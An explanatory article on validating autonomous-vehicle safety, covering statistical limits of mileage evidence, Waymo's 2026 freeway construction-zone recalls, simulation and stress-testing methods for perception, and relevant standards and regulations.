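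In two hypothetical cities, a driverless car meets a surprise it can't handle once every million miles. The first city has ten kinds of surprise and the second has 10,000, all equally likely within each city. After 270 million miles, each fleet has met about 270 surprises, and the developers fix every kind they have seen. In the first city they have seen all ten, so the failures stop. In the second they have seen only about 266 of the 10,000, so the cars still fail about 97% as often as before.

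The failure rate before the repairs is the same in both cities, so it doesn't show how well the repairs will work. How often surprises repeat is more informative. The share of surprises whose kind has appeared only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, a result that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. This share is almost zero in the first city and about 97% in the second. In practice, it depends on how developers sort the surprises, since a flooded underpass and a flooded car park could count as one kind or two.

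Real roads probably lie between these extremes. Waymo's recalls mostly concern problems that recurred, such as the 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which is some evidence that developers can find and fix common weaknesses. But a manufacturer is more likely to notice a pattern than a one-off failure, so the rarest failures may never lead to a recall. Zoox's smoke recall, which followed a single known incident, is an exception.

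The rule of three applies to independent failures, but thousands of cars running the same software can make the same mistake on the same night, so a fleet's failures may come in clusters. If failures always came in clusters of seven cars, *n* miles without a failure would rule out only rates above 21 failures per *n* miles, seven times the usual bound.

### New roads and new software

Waymo's record comes mostly from city streets. Quartz reports that analysts have criticised the data because the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Public rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles began only in November 2025, according to Fox News. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because it has too few miles on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported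 crashes.

The results seem to carry over between similar places. Waymo found fewer injury crashes in all five areas it analysed, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This is a good reason to expect fewer injuries in another warm city with a detailed map, but a much weaker reason to expect the same on a freeway or an icy street.

Software updates create a similar difficulty because they change the system being measured. Waymo combines crashes from all its releases and points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. The combined data is reasonable for estimating how much good the service has done so far, but it can't show whether the latest update introduced a fault.

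Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and uses the same software release for six weeks. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes in those 24 million miles, so if the fleet had none, that would be good evidence that the release avoids such crashes better than they do. At the national rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is only about 0.25, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence that the release is better at avoiding fatal crashes.

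Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can introduce a problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) ties the fault to software dated between 20 August and 5 November 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus switched off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy worked. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo reported installing it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

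### Waymo's freeway construction failures

Waymo's freeway service took its cars onto new roads while their software was changing, and the cars kept meeting the same hazard in different forms. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

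On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. According to the report, this happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both.

A car can detect every cone and still fail to recognise a closure. If the software treats the cones as separate small obstacles, it may identify the space between two of them as drivable. This is a perception failure, and the remedy is software that recognises a row of cones as a closure.

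A car may enter a closed lane even when perception has correctly marked it as closed. The planner must weigh entering the lane against other dangers, such as a fast vehicle approaching from behind. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is too low, the car will swerve into it to avoid a minor risk elsewhere. A higher penalty could prevent this, but a car that had failed to notice the closure would need better recognition. Both errors put the car in the closed lane, so engineers can't tell them apart by counting incursions. They have to check the car's recorded data to see whether it had marked the lane as closed.

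Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The update addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

The failures recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

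California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall over the closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy.

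News reports on the autumn incidents don't establish whether the cars failed to recognize objects or recognized them but gave them the wrong priority. The car that tried to pass the highway patrol may have identified the police vehicles correctly, but not as a deliberate roadblock. A second recall filed the same day followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for that problem on 6 November.

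None of the reported closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have worsened Waymo's injury statistics even if those had covered freeways. California's decision was still reasonable, because there were too few incidents to rule out a high risk of collision. The recall report and Rivers together describe 24 in spring and autumn. If these were independent, 24 without a collision would rule out only risks above about 12% per incident, and a 12% chance of hitting something where people work on foot would be unacceptable. The actual limit is higher, because the three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure and so weren't independent.

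It is harder to judge whether the June update helped. The recall report describes 13 incidents over 38 days in spring, and Rivers reports 11 over 40 days in autumn. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and neither source gives the freeway mileage or the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The update may have made incursions much rarer per closure or done very little. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's point that the November incidents happened despite the corrective measures.

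Wrongly entering a closure is a failure better measured per closure than per mile. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake. If a car made a mistake and engineers changed the software in response, much of the earlier evidence would no longer apply and they would have to start counting again. Waymo can gather some of the evidence through supervised driving, and it told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

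## Testing rare conditions without waiting for them on the road

Ordinary driving includes too few miles in fog to judge how safe a car is in it, so developers also add fog to recorded data, simulate it or fill a hall with it. Each method replaces part of the real situation, so the results are useful only if the car makes similar errors in the test and on the road.

### Corrupted recordings and injected faults

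The cheapest method is to add fog, noise or a blind patch to the sensor data from a recorded drive and compare the software's output with its output on the original data. The road and traffic are identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the corruption. But the recording doesn't change in response to the software, so if the software misses a parked car, the recorded car still drives around it. Developers therefore have to assume that errors on recordings predict errors in driving.

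Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that they do so only moderately well. The researchers tested 72 camera and lidar corruptions on recordings, then tried those that ran fast enough on a real Volkswagen driving along a street with parked cars. One network steered the car directly from camera images. A separate system used lidar to find obstacles and plan a path around them.

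For the camera network, steering errors on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failures on the street, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. Localised noise left 94% of the lidar detections intact on average, yet the car collided at every severity level. When points were randomly removed, only 74% of detections remained, but the car finished its route even at the highest level. During the real drives, parked cars briefly vanished from the lidar detections and reappeared. Such gaps barely change an average, but they can leave an obstacle out of the planner's input just when the car needs to avoid it.

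The experiment used one street, a speed of 20 kilometres per hour and fairly simple software, so results for a commercial taxi might be quite different. The findings are still a good reason not to rank hazards by recorded data alone.

Some detailed weather models are also too slow for a moving car. One snow model took about 36 seconds to process a lidar scan, when the limit was 0.2 seconds, so the researchers wrote a rougher version. Rough corruptions can still be useful for training. After training on corrupted images, the steering network completed all 12 drives with real mud, raindrops, glare or a wet road, while the original network completed one. Both networks had learned to drive on the test street, so the improvement may not carry over to other roads.

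Fault injection applies the same idea to broken equipment. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues alters recorded sensor data, while *FaultGene* (2026) describes a setup that includes the driving computer. This setup delays sensor timestamps, shifts the stored sensor positions and flips individual bits in the processors, so engineers can trace an error from the chip to the steering. Fault injection shows how a system handles a particular fault, assuming the injected fault resembles the real one, which is a safer assumption for a flipped bit than for a muddy lens.

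### Searching for likely failures

Random rain added to a recording may never produce the pattern that makes the tracker fail. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for that pattern. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to lidar perception.

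They used 123 clear-weather recordings from the nuScenes dataset, each 20 seconds long. A physics-based program simulated rain by removing some lidar points, shifting others and adding false ones. For each recording, the search works like this:

1. The algorithm chooses a rain disturbance for the next lidar scan, and the program calculates how probable that disturbance is.
2. The detector, tracker and prediction software process the altered scan.
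3. If the tracker loses a vehicle or misplaces it by more than 2 metres, the run ends as a failure. It also ends if the final position in even the best of the five most confident predictions is more than 15 metres off.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm receives a penalty, which is larger for a less probable disturbance, and moves on to the next scan. If the recording ends without a failure, the penalty is very large.
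5. The algorithm starts again, up to 2,000 times, and favours choices that earned small penalties before.

The penalty for a disturbance of probability *p* is −log *p*. Adding these penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the smallest total penalty is the most probable one.

In a simpler demonstration, each lidar point on one car had a 10% chance of disappearing. Each missing point made a sequence nine times less likely, so the algorithm searched for failures with few missing points. In one that it found, 15 points disappeared from the front of the car in a single scan. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An existing attack method removed 112 points and hid the car completely.

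The table gives the share of recordings in which the adaptive search found a failure, compared with a random search that had the same number of tries.

| Simulated rain | Failures counted | Adaptive search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm an hour | Tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour | Tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour | Prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

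The search had up to 2,000 tries at each recording, so these figures are not failure rates for driving in rain. Even the most probable failure it found may be very improbable. But some of the failures are easy to imagine on a real street. In one, a neighbouring car drove straight ahead from a traffic light, and the simulated rain made it appear to turn into the test car's lane, which could make the test car brake hard needlessly. The search can find sequences that no engineer would have written down, but only from effects that the rain program can produce.

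### Full simulation and its gap to reality

A full simulator builds a 3D scene, calculates what each sensor would record and lets the car respond. It can place a pedestrian behind a van in fog without endangering anyone, then repeat the scene with small changes. The results are valid if the perception system makes the same errors on simulated data as it would on real data.

Clean simulated lidar leaves out many sources of error. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) lists noise in the measured range, indirect reflections, missing points and pulses that hit two surfaces at once. The contents of the scene can matter just as much. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) studied lidars mounted beside intersections and trained detectors on simulated copies of the sites. The copies differed from the real data in several ways, most of which better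 physics alone would not correct. They had no walking pedestrians, and each frame contained about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the real test data. Simulated objects were also smaller and sparser, and one copy was offset from the real sensor's position.

Running the same detector on a real scene and its simulated copy can measure the gap between simulation and reality. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives from two urban districts in South Korea in simulation. Three camera detectors trained on real images kept 48% to 58% of their average precision on the simulated images. After an image-generating network made the simulated images look more realistic, the detectors kept 59% to 69%.

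Part of that loss comes from misplaced vehicles. The corners of the simulated vehicles were on average 0.57 metres from those of the real ones, so a detector could locate a simulated car perfectly and still get a lower score. The loss is therefore larger than the difference in appearance alone would cause.

The gap also depends on whether the images are used for training or testing. One of the detectors scored 6.9 out of 100 on real roads after training on the plain simulated images, 33.9 with the more realistic ones and 37.6 with real images. The more realistic images were nearly as good as real ones for training. Testing is more demanding, because the detector has to make the same errors in each simulated scene as it would in the real one.

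Statistical similarity is even weaker evidence. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports close agreement between generated and real lidar data in rain and snow on several statistical measures. But two sets of scans can have the same overall distribution of signal strength even if a detector misses a pedestrian in only one of them.

A network can give the right answer on a simulated image for the wrong reason. It might steer by the lane markings in a real image but by a flaw in the sky in the simulated copy. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by finding the smallest change to each image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The parts of the image that change most indicate what the output depends on.

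One study compared 96 real images with copies from ten image generators, using three driving networks, giving 2,880 cases. In 426 of these (15%), the copy ranked well on appearance and on the network's output but badly on the evidence the network used. The ranking is relative, so 15% is not an error rate, and a second way of locating the evidence often ranked the generators differently. A more useful result is that on separate scenes, agreement in output had almost no correlation with agreement in evidence, so matching outputs are not enough to validate a simulator.

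Researchers also have little real bad-weather data to compare with. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one real fog test set, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result from their simulated fog against real measurements.

Simulated driving differs from real driving in more than its sensors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared the two using a small-scale vehicle, and assessed actuation and behaviour separately from perception. If a simulated car brakes better than the real one, it can stop in time after a detection that would be too late on the road.

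### Disagreement between detectors

Simulation can also show where detectors disagree. In a February 2026 study, Vassilev and colleagues ran five image detectors as a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. At each distance they calculated the mean of the five confidence scores and the standard deviation, which measures disagreement. If three detectors score the sign at 0.9 and two miss it, scoring it 0, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Five scores of 0.54 would have the same mean but a standard deviation of zero.

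The detectors passed if the mean reached 0.75 before the car was within its dry-road stopping distance of about 26 metres, and then stayed at or above that level. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenes (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenes used harsher weather and more obstructions, such as trees and graffiti.

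Even in clear weather, an obstruction could make the detectors fail. In one scene, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean was almost zero at the stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. On a rainy night with the ambulance there, the mean rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres. A planner that cancelled braking during such a drop would lose braking time. The researchers chose these scenes as illustrations, so the scenes don't show how often such failures happen.

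The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, the mean fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered before the car reached its stopping distance. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. Their standard deviation was close to zero because they all made the same mistake. This makes agreement between detectors weak evidence that perception is right, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

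These two drives support the simulated results only in broad terms. The simulator, CARLA, simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur that real cameras produce at speed.

### Imitating errors instead of sensors

A perception error model skips the sensors altogether. The simulator knows where every object is, adds realistic mistakes to that list and passes it to the planner. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes this as

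PEM(*W*) = *W* + *ε*

Here *W* is the true state of the surroundings and *ε* is the error. The paper mainly covers random jumps, measurement noise and limited bias, such as a car that always appears slightly too far away. Developers can use this method to find out which errors the planner tolerates, with much less computing than simulating every pixel and laser pulse.

The model also has to reproduce how errors persist from frame to frame, because a model with independent errors could make a dangerous car look safe. If perception misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in 10 billion when the misses are independent, but about 4% when each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame.

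Error models also assume that errors measured in one setting apply in another, but a model built from dry-road data contains no information about fog. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses modeled errors as a stand-in for degraded perception, and cautions that they don't replace a detailed simulation. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly adds false perceptions to the output, regardless of which component might have caused them.

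### Weather chambers and test tracks

Fog halls and sprinkler tracks expose real sensors to real water, so nobody has to model how a droplet scatters light. But the tests are only realistic if the artificial weather resembles natural weather. A large raindrop normally falls at about 9 metres per second, but one released from a height of 5 metres reaches only about 7.5. Because these drops fall more slowly, the air near the ground holds about 20% more of them than in natural rain with the same measured rainfall. Halls are also too short to test whether a car detects a truck 150 metres away.

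Test tracks add a moving car and physical targets. Soft foam cars let engineers test emergency braking without causing damage, provided that cameras and radar detect the foam much as they would a real car. Cardboard boxes can show how the car is designed to handle an object of unknown weight. Metal targets can test for needless braking. In one test in the 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate lying flat on the road.

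Track tests are slow to repeat. With 95% confidence, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

### From failures per encounter to failures per mile

These tests measure how often a car fails when it meets a hazard. To estimate the risk on the road, developers also need to know how often it meets one:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

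Suppose a fleet finds 25 boxes in its lane over 500,000 miles, or one every 20,000 miles. In separate tests, the car handles 1,500 varied boxes without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about one in 500, so on the road it should fail at most once every 10 million miles. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million failure-free miles. If one box in 20 is heavy, and the car is no more likely to fail with heavy boxes than with light ones, it should hit a heavy box at most once every 200 million miles.

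An error in either factor changes the result by the same proportion. A count of 25 has a random error of about 40%, so the fleet might meet a box every 14,000 miles. The limit would then be one failure every 7 million miles. If the real failure rate were also five times higher than the test rate because the test boxes were easier to detect, the limit would be one every 1.4 million miles. Adding more easy boxes to the test wouldn't correct the error in the failure rate.

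The test must also include difficult conditions in the same proportion as on the road. Suppose the car fails with one box in 20 on wet nights and one in 1,000 at other times. If 10% of boxes on the road appear on wet nights, the overall failure rate is about one in 170. If only 1% of boxes in the test appear on wet nights, the measured rate is about one in 670, roughly a quarter of the real one.

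A fleet that uses its own perception to count encounters with boxes leaves out every box it failed to detect. If it overlooks one in five, the encounter rate is 20% too low, and a failure rate based on the counted boxes omits all of those misses. People therefore need to check a sample of the raw recordings for missed boxes.

A fuller calculation includes what the car does after detecting the hazard. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) estimates how perception failures and bad driving decisions, separately and together, change the probability of serious and minor accidents.

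### What standards and regulators require

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't handle a situation. It uses the term "triggering condition" for something in a scene that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun behind a traffic light. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer tests how the car responds to known hazardous scenarios and improves the response. They must also search for unknown ones, for example with varied simulations and long test drives, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no numerical target for that risk, so the developer must choose and justify one.

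UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For boxes, the claim might be a maximum number of collisions per mile, with the encounter count and the test results as evidence. The argument would also have to justify assuming that test boxes resemble those on the road. An assessor can challenge each step, but UL 4600 sets no minimum distance at which a car must detect a box in fog.

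Laws on perception in bad weather are mostly general too. The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated driving system (ADS) must detect objects in rain or fog. NHTSA's emergency braking rule takes effect no earlier than September 2029. Its tests exclude rain, fog and driving towards a low sun, so passing them will show little about how a car performs in the conditions covered by the Tesla visibility investigation.

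The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a system to recognise the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD), including rain, snow and fog. The manufacturer sets the limits, and the car must respond when it reaches them. A more specific United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, which the EU and the UK both use, requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its view and compensate, for example by slowing down or not switching on. At the rule's original top speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the system must see at least 46 metres ahead. With the braking figures used earlier for debris, a car would need about 31 metres to stop from that speed on a dry road but 55 on a wet one, so a car that sees only 46 metres ahead must slow down in rain.

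The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not set a separate safety figure for fog. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### Conditions nobody thought to test

Developers can test only the conditions they have thought of, and even a short list of these can produce too many combinations to test. Ten factors at five levels each give almost 10 million combinations. Vassilev and colleagues ran into this problem and suggest random sampling or a guided search, but neither method covers factors the developers left out.

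Mathematical analysis can cover some objects that nobody imagined. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues studied a simple lidar algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by their slope. They proved how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to detect it, given the lidar's beam angles and the shape of the ground. The result doesn't depend on what the object is. The required height was always below half a metre at distances up to 75 metres. When they ran the algorithm on Waymo's public recordings and checked the apparent misses by hand, they found no obstacle it had failed to detect.

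This is a strong guarantee for cars and standing adults. It doesn't cover a low plank, and the proof doesn't apply if fog stops the laser pulses from returning. The algorithm also can't determine whether an object is worth braking for.

For other surprises, developers rely on monitoring cars in service, which is part of both ISO 21448 and UL 4600. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will encounter a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles about 20 times a year. If the cars save data whenever they brake hard, call for help or get conflicting sensor readings, engineers can find that situation, recreate it in simulation and vary it.

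This works well for hazards that recur and show up in the recorded data. It works less well for missed hazards that cause no incident, because a car that passes an undetected plank in the next lane may record nothing unusual. It also exposes the public to a hazard before the developer learns of it.

Monitoring also helps only if the developer acts on the results, as Uber failed to do with the jaywalkers on its Tempe route.
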